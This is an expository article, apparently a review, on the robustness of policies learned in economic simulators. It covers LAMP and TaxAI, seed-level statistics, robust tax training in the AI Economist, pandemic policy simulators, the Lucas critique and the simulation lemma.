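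Language may still be useful in TaxAI despite the MAPPO comparison. Ma and colleagues report only average rewards for that comparison, so language may have made the economy last longer. They also report no MAPPO results for the slowdown or the crisis, where language might help more. Plain MAPPO's reward could fall by up to 0.40 in the slowdown and 0.43 in the crisis and still match that of the main version of LAMP. If it fell only as much as the rule-based method's, it would be 8.40 in the slowdown and 8.37 in the crisis, higher than LAMP's in both. Testing MAPPO with and without language in both regimes would take 32 runs, with eight seeds per condition, and no other missing experiment would tell us more about whether language helps in a crisis.

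### Is the shift equally new to every method?

Effective robustness is a fair comparison only when the test before the shift resembles each model's training data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, with models trained on the much larger ImageNet. When they controlled only for accuracy on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models scored 3.9 percentage points higher than expected on one new set of small images. When they controlled for accuracy on both collections, this advantage shrank to 0.6 points, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone had understated the ImageNet models' ability.

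The same issue affected CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. CLIP seemed unusually robust when researchers used ImageNet as the starting point, but Shi and colleagues found that much of this advantage disappeared when they also tested CLIP-like models on data resembling the models' training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) likewise traced CLIP's robustness to its training data.

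In LAMP's test, the crisis is a departure from training conditions only for the methods trained in the stable regime. A prompted language model such as ReAct learned from text that includes accounts of recessions and probably economics papers on the Bewley–Aiyagari model, which the prompts name. The stable regime is not clearly closer to that text than the crisis is, so ReAct's drop does not measure how well learned behavior carries over to new conditions. The rule-based method's result does not measure this either, because the method applies a fixed economic formula and was not trained.

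LAMP combines a trained actor with a language model whose training data includes text about crises. If LAMP adapts well, the actor may have learned a flexible rule, or the language model may have recognised a pattern from that text.

So far, there is little evidence that training on text about recessions limits a method's losses in TaxAI. All four prompt-only methods lost more reward in the slowdown than LAMP, MADDPG, the rule-based method or random choice. Reflexion lost about 3 points in both regimes, although it uses the same language model as the others. The prompt-only methods never learn the interest rate or the depreciation rate. TaxAI also has no layoffs or household debt, so accounts of real recessions may suggest actions that make little sense there.

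Researchers could test whether this background knowledge helps by disguising the economy. The prompts would leave out the model's name and call wages and wealth "quantity A" and "quantity B", while the numbers and the goal stayed the same. If the disguise lowered LAMP's reward more in a crisis than in the stable regime, this knowledge must have helped.

### What eight seeds can establish

Even a real advantage can be hard to distinguish from luck with eight seeds per method. The standard error measures how much a difference between two averages would typically vary if researchers repeated the whole experiment. For two methods with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

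√((s₁² + s₂²)/8).

In the slowdown, LAMP's mean reward is 1.26 higher than ReAct's. The standard deviation over eight runs each is 0.12 for LAMP and 0.22 for ReAct, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.09. The table applies this calculation to several comparisons. Its intervals extend slightly more than two standard errors on either side, because eight runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

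| LAMP compared with | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, reward in slowdown | 1.26 | 0.09 | 1.06 to 1.46 |
| ReAct, reward in crisis | 1.13 | 0.09 | 0.95 to 1.31 |
| Rule-based, reward in slowdown | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.44 to 1.20 |
| ReAct, growth of reward lead in slowdown | 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.10 to 0.46 |
| Rule-based, growth of reward lead in slowdown | −0.10 | 0.21 | −0.54 to 0.34 |
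| ReAct, welfare in slowdown | 20 | 246 | −560 to 600 |
| ReAct, welfare in crisis | 220 | 113 | −45 to 485 |

LAMP's reward leads are far too large to be due to chance. Changes in those leads are much less certain, because each combines four noisy averages instead of two. Only LAMP's lead over Reflexion clearly grew. Its leads over ReAct and the rule-based method may have grown, shrunk or stayed the same. Researchers would need about 36 seeds per method and regime to have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of 0.18 in the lead over ReAct.

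The welfare results are weaker still. Ma and colleagues report that LAMP's welfare is 1.0% higher than ReAct's in the slowdown, but this lead of 20 is less than a tenth of its standard error. The crisis lead of 220 is nearly twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

These calculations assume that each published standard deviation is the spread across the eight runs, that runs of different methods are independent, and that averages of eight runs vary roughly symmetrically. The last assumption is doubtful for welfare, which depends heavily on a few early collapses. For example, if six of LAMP's slowdown runs lasted 300 years and two lasted 125, the average and spread would be close to the published figures. If one of those two had also lasted 300 years, LAMP's average welfare would have been about 180 higher, and its lead would have been 200 instead of 20.

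What the standard errors measure also depends on whether each seed was a separate training run. Ma and colleagues write that they used several seeds to account for chance in learning and in the language model's text, which suggests that they trained each method eight times. If they instead trained each method once and tested it eight times, the standard errors leave out variation between training runs, and MADDPG's poor score could come from a single failed run.

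### Comparing methods on the same seeds

Researchers can often reduce the uncertainty without more runs by giving both methods the same seeds and comparing them seed by seed. If a seed brings one method bad luck, it may do the same to the other, and subtraction removes this shared luck. With n seeds, the variance of the average difference is

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)/n,

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the two standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the methods' results across seeds. The standard error is the square root of this variance. When ρ is zero, the formula gives the same result as independent runs. When the two spreads are equal and ρ is 0.9, the variance falls by 90%.

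Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tried this in an extended version of TaxAI with 100 households. The government could pay households a universal basic income in one version of the economy but not in the other. Sharma trained and tested both versions on the same 22 seeds, for 44 runs in total, with a government that aimed for both growth and equality.

The option of a basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth by 0.039. With paired seeds, the 95% interval for this effect was −0.052 to −0.027, which is clear evidence of a reduction. When Sharma analysed the runs as if they were independent, the interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Both analyses gave the same estimate because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages.

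Wealth inequality in the two versions had a correlation of 0.963 across seeds. At that correlation, and with equal spreads, 44 paired runs are as informative as about 1,200 independent ones. Sharma suggests that each seed leads training towards one of a few kinds of tax system, and that adding a basic income changes the details but not the kind. When the government aimed only for growth, the correlation was lower, at 0.681, and the paired interval for the difference in wealth inequality included zero.

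Pairing runs by seed might make the comparison between LAMP and the rule-based method much more precise, because the two methods' runs seem to have ended early on similar schedules. LAMP's welfare lead in the slowdown is 220, with a standard error of about 326 if the runs are independent. If the two methods used the same seeds and their welfare had a correlation of 0.95, the standard error would fall to about 78, and the lead would be hard to attribute to chance.

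Pairing runs would make the comparison with ReAct only slightly more precise, because ReAct's welfare barely varies between runs and there is almost no shared variation to remove. Even with a perfect correlation, the standard error of LAMP's welfare lead over ReAct in the slowdown would fall only from 246 to 222, still more than ten times the lead of 20. In the crisis it would fall from 113 to 92, which would make the lead of 220 just large enough to be significant at the usual 5% level.

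If the seeds that help one method tend to hurt the other, ρ is negative and pairing makes the comparison noisier than independent runs would. Pairing also does not help if the seed does not control the main sources of randomness. For example, LAMP's language model may produce different text on each run even with the same simulator seed, unless the researchers also fix the randomness in text generation.

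A subtler failure occurs when one method draws more random numbers than the other. Suppose random households use extra draws to choose their savings and hours. If those draws come from the same sequence as the productivity shocks, every later shock differs from the one LAMP's households receive, even though both runs started from the same seed. Using separate sequences for shocks and choices would prevent this.

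Sharma also changed TaxAI in a way that affects any comparison with LAMP. With a basic income, so many runs exceeded the limit on total consumption that Sharma stopped ending them for this reason and penalised the government's reward instead. LAMP's economies can still collapse. If one method's run ended in year 50 and the other's, with the same seed, continued, the correlation between the two methods' welfare would be weaker.

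Ma and colleagues started all methods from identical conditions but do not state whether the methods shared seeds. They publish only averages and standard deviations, so readers cannot calculate ρ, which requires each run's result. A file with the results of all 192 runs would allow a paired comparison if the seeds match.

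## When the people in the economy behave differently

In LAMP's slowdown and crisis, the economy changes while households' preferences stay the same. But a government may learn a tax policy in an economy where people work hard for a little extra money, then apply it to people who care less about money or make more mistakes. This is a distribution shift even if nothing else in the economy has changed.

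Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) tested learned tax policies in this way in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, which predates LAMP. Unlike Ma and colleagues, they also trained policies for each of the changed conditions, so readers can see how much worse a policy does when it was trained with people who behave differently from those in the test.

### Four people who build houses

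The test used the income tax simulator from *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021). Four people move around a grid, collect stone and wood, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. A run has ten tax years. At the start of each year, the government sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end, it collects the tax and shares the revenue equally.

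Each person's utility is

(C^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) − L,

where C is the person's coins, L the labour they have done and η their risk aversion. The higher η is, the faster extra coins lose their value. Zhao and colleagues trained the main tax policy with η at 0.23 and tested it at 0.11, 0.19 and 0.27.

These small differences in η change how people respond to a tax. For example, someone with 100 coins might be able to earn 10 more by building a house, which takes 2.1 units of labour, plus at least 0.42 to gather the stone and wood. By the utility formula, and ignoring any share of the tax revenue, the house stops being worth the effort at a tax rate of about 58% if η is 0.11, 27% if it is 0.23, and 12% if it is 0.27. A 20% tax would therefore stop only the person with the highest η from building.

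Two further tests made people's choices more random. The learning method gives people a small bonus for varying their actions, and the tests raised its strength from 0.025, the value in normal training, to 0.25 and 2.5. In every test the taxpayers had learned how to behave under the new settings, so only the tax policy had not been trained on them.

The government tries to maximize welfare, which is equality multiplied by total income, and the tests score policies on the same measure. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same and 0 when one person has everything. If four people have 300, 100, 50 and 50 coins, equality is 0.47 and welfare is about 233. An economy that produced 300 coins and shared them equally would score 300. Percentage differences in welfare are meaningful, unlike those in LAMP's rewards, because zero coins is a real zero. But welfare ignores effort. People who care less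 about money earn less, so welfare falls even if the tax policy suits them perfectly. Scores are therefore comparable only between policies tested on the same taxpayers.

### A formula to compete with

Zhao and colleagues compared the learned taxes with no tax at all, with US federal tax rates from 2018, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The Saez formula weighs what society gains by taxing high incomes against the income that people stop earning because of the tax. For an income z, the tax rate on the next coin should be

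(1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e).

G is the weight the government gives to an extra coin for people who earn more than z, compared with an extra coin for an average person. The number a depends on how incomes are distributed, and is high when few people earn much more than z. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each coin they earn. If G is 0.2 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 12%.

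Those two elasticities come from the simulator. Zheng and colleagues estimated e from incomes under different flat taxes, as an economist might, and found about 0.87, but when they tried many values in the formula, welfare was highest at about 3. They attribute much of the difference to trade. If a higher tax leads the most skilled builder to build less, that builder buys less stone and wood, so the others earn less even though their own tax rate has not changed. The formula leaves out such effects.

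Zheng and colleagues used the better-performing value, so their Saez tax benefited from tuning inside the simulator. The tax also recalculates G and a from recent incomes, which lets it adjust when people earn less. But Saez derived the formula for an economy in which everyone decides once, and the formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities, not equality times income. In a simple economy like that, the learned policy set nearly the same tax rates as the formula.

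### How the learned taxes transferred

The table gives welfare with standard errors. "Robust" is the policy from the remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose, described below.

| Tax policy | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.23 | η = 0.27 | Noise 0.25 | Noise 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 527 ± 2 | 427 ± 1 | 326 ± 1 | 162 ± 1 | 248 ± 2 | 112 ± 0 |
| US federal | 637 ± 5 | 497 ± 2 | 335 ± 8 | 150 ± 2 | 270 ± 1 | 121 ± 0 |
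| Saez | 597 ± 3 | 487 ± 4 | 381 ± 1 | 189 ± 1 | 265 ± 0 | 127 ± 0 |
| Learned at 0.23 | 628 ± 5 | 515 ± 1 | 386 ± 2 | 123 ± 13 | 267 ± 0 | 129 ± 1 |
| Learned at 0.11 | 683 ± 7 | 506 ± 1 | 253 ± 5 | 140 ± 1 | 255 ± 2 | 129 ± 0 |
| Learned at 0.19 | 665 ± 9 | 543 ± 6 | 308 ± 17 | 82 ± 29 | 256 ± 3 | 131 ± 1 |
| Learned at 0.27 | 603 ± 3 | 477 ± 1 | 339 ± 11 | 137 ± 10 | 266 ± 0 | 129 ± 0 |
| Learned with noise 0.25 | 625 ± 10 | 501 ± 7 | 324 ± 2 | 121 ± 25 | 263 ± 0 | 128 ± 0 |
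| Learned with noise 2.5 | 636 ± 3 | 246 ± 33 | 104 ± 27 | 49 ± 10 | 251 ± 4 | 135 ± 1 |
| Robust | 646 ± 6 | 514 ± 12 | 375 ± 9 | 164 ± 9 | 266 ± 2 | 131 ± 2 |

The main learned tax scores 386 in the conditions it was trained in, 1.3% more than the Saez tax, which scores 381. Zheng and colleagues reported a 12% lead in an economy of four people. The two studies differed in how they chose which training runs to count, which may explain part of the gap.

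The learned tax also beats Saez at risk aversions of 0.11 and 0.19, where people value money more than in training. At 0.27 it scores 123 against 189 for Saez, and the economy would have scored higher with no tax at all. An increase of 0.04 in risk aversion did far more damage than a decrease of 0.12. The example of the house suggests why. A tax that people tolerate at 0.23 is also tolerable at 0.11, but at 0.27 it may stop them working. The policy trained at 0.11 fits this explanation, since it scores 253 at 0.23, well below the 326 that the economy reaches without taxes.

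Noise lowered welfare under most policies and brought their scores closer together. At the highest noise level, all ten policies scored between 112 and 135. The policy trained at that level scored higher there (135) than in normal conditions (104).

### A failure to transfer or a failure to learn?

Most of the 66-point gap between the learned tax and the Saez formula at 0.27 comes from a failure to learn a good tax for these people, rather than from training at 0.23. The policy trained at 0.27 scores only 137 there, which is 14 points (standard error about 16) more than the policy trained at 0.23 and 52 less than Saez. Training with the right people would therefore have closed only about a fifth of the gap.

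At the lower values the pattern reverses. At 0.11, the policy trained at that value scores 683, which is 55 more than the policy trained at 0.23. At 0.19, the policy trained at that value scores 28 more than the policy trained at 0.23. A comparison with Saez alone would not show these losses from transfer, because the transferred policy scores higher than Saez.

Learning may have been poor at 0.27 because people who find work barely worthwhile stop working while the government is still trying out high taxes. Zheng and colleagues had already found that people who face the full cost of labour too early in training can settle on doing nothing, so they phased in labour costs and taxes. They also kept tax rates varied early on, which Rawat explains teaches people to respond to many different rates.

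*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction in general terms. It splits the gap between an agent's choices and perfectly rational ones into an extrinsic part, which grows as the environment shifts, and an intrinsic part, which more varied training can reduce. In the tax experiment, the intrinsic part would matter most at 0.27 and the extrinsic part at 0.11.

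### Preparing for the worst response

The remedy is to train the government against the worst behaviour people might plausibly show. Zhao and colleagues explain the danger with a small game. A leader chooses T or B, and a follower sees the choice and then chooses L or R. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 100, 100 | 50, 99 |
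| B | 99, 100 | 99, 99 |

A leader who expects a perfectly rational follower chooses T and gets 100. But the follower loses only 1 by playing R, and that mistake cuts the leader's payoff to 50. Choosing B guarantees the leader 99, which is 1 less than T gives if the follower behaves as expected and 49 more if it doesn't.

A max-min objective makes this choice systematically. For each tax policy, it finds the response that produces the lowest welfare, and then it picks the policy whose lowest welfare is highest:

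max over taxes of (min over responses in X of welfare).

The government's choice of policy depends on X, the set of responses that it prepares for. If X contained every possible response, the worst one would be that nobody works, and no tax could help. Zhao and colleagues instead start with equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which nobody could gain by switching to some other fixed choice. They then add approximate equilibria, in which a person could gain by switching, but only up to a slack ε. In the game, a slack of 1 adds the follower's slip to X, so the leader chooses B.

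The slack covers both people who make mistakes and people with unexpected preferences. Suppose the government's estimate of how much someone likes each outcome is off by at most 1. It thinks the person values A at 10 and B at 11.9, when the true values are 11 and 10.9. The person sensibly chooses A, but to the government this looks like a mistake that loses 1.9 in value. In general, an error of γ in the estimated preferences requires a slack of up to 2γ. Zhao and colleagues' formula has γ instead, which would be 1 in this example, less than the 1.9 needed.

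Finding the worst equilibrium is computationally intractable in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that an efficient method can come close in "smooth" games, where one person's change of behaviour has a limited effect on everyone's total payoff. But the procedure in the proof is too slow for the tax simulator, so they replaced part of it with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the proof does not cover the modified method. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) reports that the theoretical problem of one cautious leader and several followers remains largely open for models with continuous time and randomness.

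The practical version, adversarial sampling, repeats four steps:

1. Copy the taxpayers and train the copies purely for their own benefit. Their gain shows how much the original taxpayers are sacrificing.
2. Compare this sacrifice with the slack. If it is too large, give the taxpayers' own interests more weight, and otherwise give them less.
3. Train the original taxpayers on the reward (λ·own reward − welfare)/(1 + λ), where λ is the weight from the previous step.
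4. Train the tax policy to raise welfare in spite of these taxpayers.

With λ at its starting value of 20, a taxpayer gives up one unit of reward only if this lowers welfare by more than 20. The taxpayers are therefore mostly selfish, but they deliberately do some damage when they lose little reward by doing so.

### How well the remedy worked

Zhao and colleagues write that the robust tax performs "within standard error of top-1 on all agent types". Their table supports this only for the training conditions, where the ranges around 375 and 386 just touch. At 0.27 the robust tax scores 164 ± 9 and Saez 189 ± 1, a gap of 25, almost three times its standard error. The robust tax trails the best policy by 37 at 0.11 and by 29 at 0.19. In the two noise tests it trails by only 4, but that is still nearly twice the gap's standard error. The claim holds in a simpler experiment with four-player matrix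 games, where the most cautious version of the method was best or close to it against all five types of opponent.

A tax that is second-best everywhere would still be useful, since a government doesn't know in advance which people it will face. Compared with the ordinary learned tax, the robust one gains 41 points at 0.27 and 18 at 0.11, loses 11 in training conditions and does about equally well elsewhere. This improves the worst case, but at 0.27 it only brings welfare back to 162, the level of an economy without taxes.

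Even this result is hard to interpret because of how the researchers selected runs. They trained nine policies by each method and dropped the bottom six evaluation runs, which apparently leaves the best three of nine. If results are normally distributed, the best three average about one standard deviation above the mean of all nine, so the table overstates performance most for methods whose training is unreliable. For the robust method, they first chose nine policies out of fifteen by their performance with taxpayers at 0.27, and they used the same setting to choose the slack from five candidates. The 0.27 column is therefore not an unseen test for the robust tax, and its 25-point deficit there is more telling because this selection should have helped it.

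Robust training lowers welfare by about 3% in normal conditions, although the difference of 11 points has a standard error of 9 and could be chance. It also used 95 processors, compared with 15 for the ordinary method. The table omits an alternative that needs less computing, which is to train the government with people whose risk aversion varies from run to run, much as Dong's insurance policy was trained on several regimes. This would aim for good average welfare rather than the best worst case. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the adversarial taxpayers justified the extra computing.

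### Beyond the edge of the set

A max-min policy has no guarantee for behaviour outside X. Suppose the follower in the small game loses 2 rather than 1 by playing R, and the leader still allows for mistakes of up to 1. The leader then rules out R, chooses T, and earns 50 if the follower makes the larger mistake. Allowing for larger mistakes would help, but a government that prepares for very hostile or erratic people may choose a poor tax for ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues do not work out which levels of risk aversion their slack covers, so it is unclear whether 0.11 or 0.27 lies inside X. Their set also contains only changes in people. Protecting a policy against LAMP's higher depreciation or interest rate would require a different set, and they leave such shifts to future work.

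People can also respond to the way a government learns. In the AI Economist, high earners moved income from one year to another to keep more of it in low tax brackets. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) analyses a leader who estimates a follower's hidden preferences from past behaviour. The follower knows this and can act to mislead the leader. The paper derives how much the leader must lose for a given amount of manipulation. Manipulation is not always harmful, however, and in one example it partly cancels an error in the leader's own estimates.

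More recent simulators use language models to make taxpayers less uniform. *TaxAgent* (2025) replaces households that follow fixed rules with language-model households, and *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers with ages, occupations and political views. In one version the workers have ordinary economic preferences, and in another they also lose utility when they are dissatisfied with their taxes. For example, an entrepreneur may resent a rate that a teacher accepts. The government is also a language model, which revises the taxes based on how the workers respond.

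This setup tests whether a government can find good taxes for a given population, but not how taxes designed for one population would work in another. A researcher could easily test that by applying the taxes from the first version of the workers to the second. The researcher would need to give workers time to adjust before measuring welfare, to avoid mistaking slow adjustment for a bad policy. Karten and colleagues found that workers took about 120 steps to adjust to a new tax. Welfare reached 62% of the best possible level when the government revised taxes every 8 steps, compared with 90% when it revised them every 128.

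### Pandemic rules and people who comply less

People can also behave differently from what the data used to build the simulator suggested. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) tested this with policies for the COVID-19 pandemic. In its simulator, the governments of the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. choose how strict their restrictions are, from 1 to 10, and the federal government chooses how much money to pay citizens. Stricter restrictions slow infections after a 29-day delay but raise unemployment. The researchers estimated both effects from 2020 data.

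Each government maximises a weighted sum of a health score and an economic score. With the estimated effects, federal welfare was 4.7% higher under the learned policies than under the real ones, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments were better off. The learned policies were stricter at the start and relaxed sooner. The 4.7% figure depends on the researchers' choice of zero for each score, which they set at the result of an extreme policy, either no restrictions or the strictest ones.

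Trott and colleagues trained their policies on the estimated effects of restrictions on transmission and unemployment. To imitate errors in those estimates, they then multiplied the effect on transmission by factors from 0.85 to 1.15 and the effect on unemployment by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. A transmission factor below 1 could mean that people obey the rules less than they did in the data. The learned policies still outperformed the real ones under most combinations of factors, and lost their advantage only when the changes were large.

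A 15% error is more serious than it sounds because infections compound. Suppose strict rules are expected to cut transmission from 0.20 to 0.10 new infections per infected person per day, and one in fourteen infected people recovers each day. Early in an outbreak, cases would then double every 24 days. If the rules reduce transmission by 15% less than expected, it falls only to 0.115 and cases double every 16 days.

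But the comparison favours the learned policies. They adjust to the infections and unemployment in the simulation, whereas the simulator replays the real policies unchanged. Real governors would also have reacted if cases had doubled faster. A fairer comparison would be with a simple rule that tightens restrictions as infections rise. The learned policies also benefited from data from all of 2020, which nobody had in March of that year.

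The grid also covers only one kind of error. It varies how strongly people respond, but the same restrictions always have the same effect, however long they have lasted. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that people may tire of restrictions and comply less the second time, and they do not endorse using the policies in practice. The simulator explained 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths in data from early 2021 that had not been used to build it, so much of the variation had causes that no setting of the two factors represents.

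Newer pandemic simulators can still have large errors. Chen and Zilka (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, compared theirs with recorded cases in six countries. Its infection totals were off by 29% in the United Kingdom and 91% in the United States. Two older types of simulator that other researchers had used to train policies were off by factors of more than 150. Most earlier studies had made no such comparison. Chen and Zilka do not model people who ignore the rules, because they consider calibration able to account for them as long as compliance doesn't change much over time.

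A government can keep updating its estimates instead of relying on one set. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the number of patients in intensive care to re-estimate, every ten days, how fast the disease spreads. It then chooses one of four levels of restrictions by averaging over many plausible estimates. Max-min training prepares for the worst response in a set chosen beforehand, whereas this method narrows the range of possibilities as evidence arrives. In a 300-day replay of England's epidemic, it put far less strain on intensive care than the government's actual decisions. However, the patient numbers in the replay came from the same type of model that the method uses for its estimates. The method therefore had to estimate unknown numbers in a model of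 the right form, which is easier than detecting that people have begun to behave in a way the model does not allow.

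## From the simulator to a real economy

Suppose a finance ministry is considering a tax rule that raised welfare in a simulated crisis. To conclude that the rule would also help in a real crisis, the ministry has to accept three claims:

1. The rule does better in the simulator than strong alternatives.
2. People, firms and markets in the simulator respond to the rule and to the shock much as real ones would.
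3. The real crisis resembles one in which researchers tested the rule.

More seeds, stronger baselines and policies trained in the crisis itself would help show that the rule performs well in the simulator. But more runs of TaxAI would not show how much less Americans would work after a tax rise. Evidence about people's responses has to come from outside the simulator, for example from past tax changes, forecasts checked against later events, or experiments with people. To judge whether a real crisis resembles a tested one, the ministry would need to compare the tested shocks with past crises and notice early when a new one is different. If it were 80% sure of each of the three claims, assuming the earlier ones were true, it should be only about 51% sure of all three.

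In the LAMP study, all households use the same method, so their joint behaviour shapes wages and wealth. A real family that used LAMP to manage its savings would be almost alone in doing so, among people who work and save differently. Researchers could test how LAMP performs in that situation by placing one LAMP household among nine that follow the economic rule.

### The Lucas critique

The best-known objection to using economic models to choose policies comes from economist Robert Lucas's 1976 paper "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique". The large models of the time relied on relationships estimated from past data, such as how much households spend when their income rises. Lucas argued that these relationships reflect the decisions that are best for people under existing policies. A new policy changes which decisions are best, so the old relationships no longer hold.

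With log utility and a discount factor of 0.975, a household in TaxAI that can foresee its income should spend 2.5% of its total resources each year, counting the present value of future income. A one-off tax cut of 100 therefore raises its spending by 2.5 in the first year. A permanent cut of 100 a year is worth 2,600 today at 4% interest, so it raises first-year spending by 65. If all past tax cuts had been one-off, an economist who estimated the effect from past data would predict 2.5 for the permanent cut too, which is too low by a factor of 26.

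The estimated relationship could still have forecast spending very well while tax cuts stayed temporary. Lucas wrote, in a passage quoted on Wikipedia, that the problem rarely matters for short-term forecasts, but that comparisons of policies using such models "are invalid regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period". A simulator's forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that it will respond realistically to a new policy.

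One remedy is to let people's expectations change along with the policy. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* did this with two existing models of the US economy, simulating different rates of money growth while assuming that people form their expectations rationally.

### What simulators with learning agents solve

Simulators such as the AI Economist go further, because the simulated people learn new behaviour when the policy changes. If the government raises a tax, they can learn to work less, even if no such tax exists in any historical data. Zheng and colleagues write that their approach "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because taxpayers and the government adapt to each other, and this does answer Lucas's objection to fixed decision rules.

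But the researchers still have to specify what people want and what they can do, and the simulated responses are only as realistic as these assumptions. In the tax experiments of the previous section, even a small rise in risk aversion made the learned tax perform much worse than the Saez formula. People may also respond in ways the simulator doesn't allow, such as moving abroad or hiding income.

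Even correct assumptions may not lead to a single prediction. In *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained 100 workers, 10 firms and a government together. In a version of the economy with exports, they found several outcomes in which no type of agent could gain much by changing its behaviour alone. They note that the outcome can depend on the starting point and the learning algorithm, neither of which has an obvious counterpart in a real economy.

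Simulated people also get far more practice than real ones. The AI Economist's taxpayers learn over hundreds of millions of simulated steps, so their behaviour may represent how real people would respond to a new tax after a long adjustment, rather than in its first year.

If LAMP's households keep their trained networks fixed in the crisis regime, they apply rules learned in one economy to another, which is what Lucas warned about. Keeping them fixed is appropriate for testing how a policy performs after a surprise, but it is a poor way to predict how a crisis would affect an economy, since real households would revise their habits.

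A fixed network can still respond to a new policy if it observes the policy and has trained with many different ones. The AI Economist's taxpayers observe tax rates and train under a wide range of them, so the same network can choose more work under one tax and less under another. TaxAI's households do not observe tax rates, so a trained household can't react to a tax rise when the government announces it.

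### How a small modelling error can grow

Mathematicians have worked out how much an error in a simulator can distort a policy's score. Kearns and Singh introduced the result, called the simulation lemma, in 2002. It applies when the same policy runs in two models with the same possible situations and choices. If the reward for each year lies between 0 and 1, the policy's values in the two models satisfy

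|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−β) + β·ε_T/(2(1−β)²).

V and V̂ are the policy's expected discounted returns in the two models, and β is the discount factor. ε_R is the largest difference between the models' rewards for a year. ε_T is the largest difference between their probabilities for what happens next, measured in each situation by summing the absolute differences over all possible outcomes. Half of this sum is the total-variation distance, the share of probability that the models assign differently.

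With TaxAI's discount factor of 0.975, the highest possible value is 1/(1−0.975) = 40. Suppose the models agree on all rewards but have a total-variation distance of 1%, so that ε_T is 0.02. The bound is then

0.975 × 0.02/(2 × 0.025²) = 15.6,

or 39% of the possible range of values. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) writes the lemma in a form that makes the growth easier to see: relative to the highest possible value, the total-variation distance is multiplied by β/(1−β), which is 39 here. A 1% error in rewards adds only 1% of the range. In the worst case, then, an error in how the economy moves from year to year does 39 times as much damage as an equally large error in rewards.

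The 39% is higher than the true worst case. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the standard proof adds another 1% of divergence between the models every year, even after their predictions no longer overlap, so after 150 years it counts 150% of the probability as misplaced. The models actually still share at least 99% of their probability after one year, 98% (0.99²) after two, and about 22% (0.99¹⁵⁰) after 150. With this correction, the largest possible gap falls from 39% to 28% of the range.

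The 28% gap can occur only in an extreme case. In Lobel and Parr's example, the economy stays in the best possible state forever in one model, but in the other it has a 1% chance each year of falling permanently into the worst state. If the worst state lasted ten years on average, the gap would be about 7%, and if it lasted a single year, about 1%. An error that makes recessions slightly too frequent is therefore much less serious than one that leaves out a permanent collapse.

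For TaxAI, the lemma has two further problems. Log utility has no lower limit, so rewards have no natural range. Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If one model predicts that capital will be exactly 100 next year and another predicts exactly 100.1, their total-variation distance is 100%, although the predictions hardly differ. In that case, even the improved bound allows a gap of 97.5% of the range. Changes in depreciation like those in LAMP's regimes can have this effect, and the lemma then gives no useful guarantee.

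It does show how accurate a simulator would have to be for this kind of bound alone to guarantee a ranking. Suppose yearly utility can vary by 10 points, and LAMP's lead of 0.82 over the rule-based method also holds for discounted utility. An error could lower LAMP's value and raise the other method's, so to preserve the ranking, each may change by at most 0.41. This requires a total-variation distance of about 0.1% or less. No one could show that a model of a national economy is that accurate, so confidence in a ranking must come from evidence about the particular errors the simulator makes.

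### A simulator fitted to US data

Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, compared a simulator with real households and the real economy in much more detail than the LAMP study did. Two of them also worked on LAMP. Their simulator runs on EconGym, but its households follow a neural network that imitates American households in the Consumer Expenditure Survey, rather than learning by trial and error. The survey interviews the same people several times. The researchers trained the network on interviews from 2014–2018 and tested it on those from 2020–2024. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the rest of the simulator to match US national data for 2015–2019.

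In the test years, the simulated distribution of household consumption overlapped the observed one by 94.9%, and the overlap for hours worked was 78.0%. The simulator had too few people without work. While 24.1% of respondents reported zero hours, only 7.0% of the network's predictions were negative and would count as zero.

The overlap can be high even when the simulator predicts individual households poorly, because it would stay the same if two households swapped their consumption. The network also starts from what each household consumed at an earlier interview and predicts only the change. Its typical error was 0.55 standard deviations of consumption, compared with about 0.62 for assuming no change. By this comparison, the network accounted for about 22% of the variation in households' consumption changes and about 11% of the variation in their changes in hours.

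It responded too strongly to falls in income. Among households whose income had fallen, the median change in consumption was −0.078 in the simulator and −0.032 in the data. These appear to be logarithmic changes, which would mean falls of roughly 7.5% and 3.1%. The simulated fall is more than twice the observed one, though Mi and colleagues call it "slightly larger", and this response is especially important in a recession.

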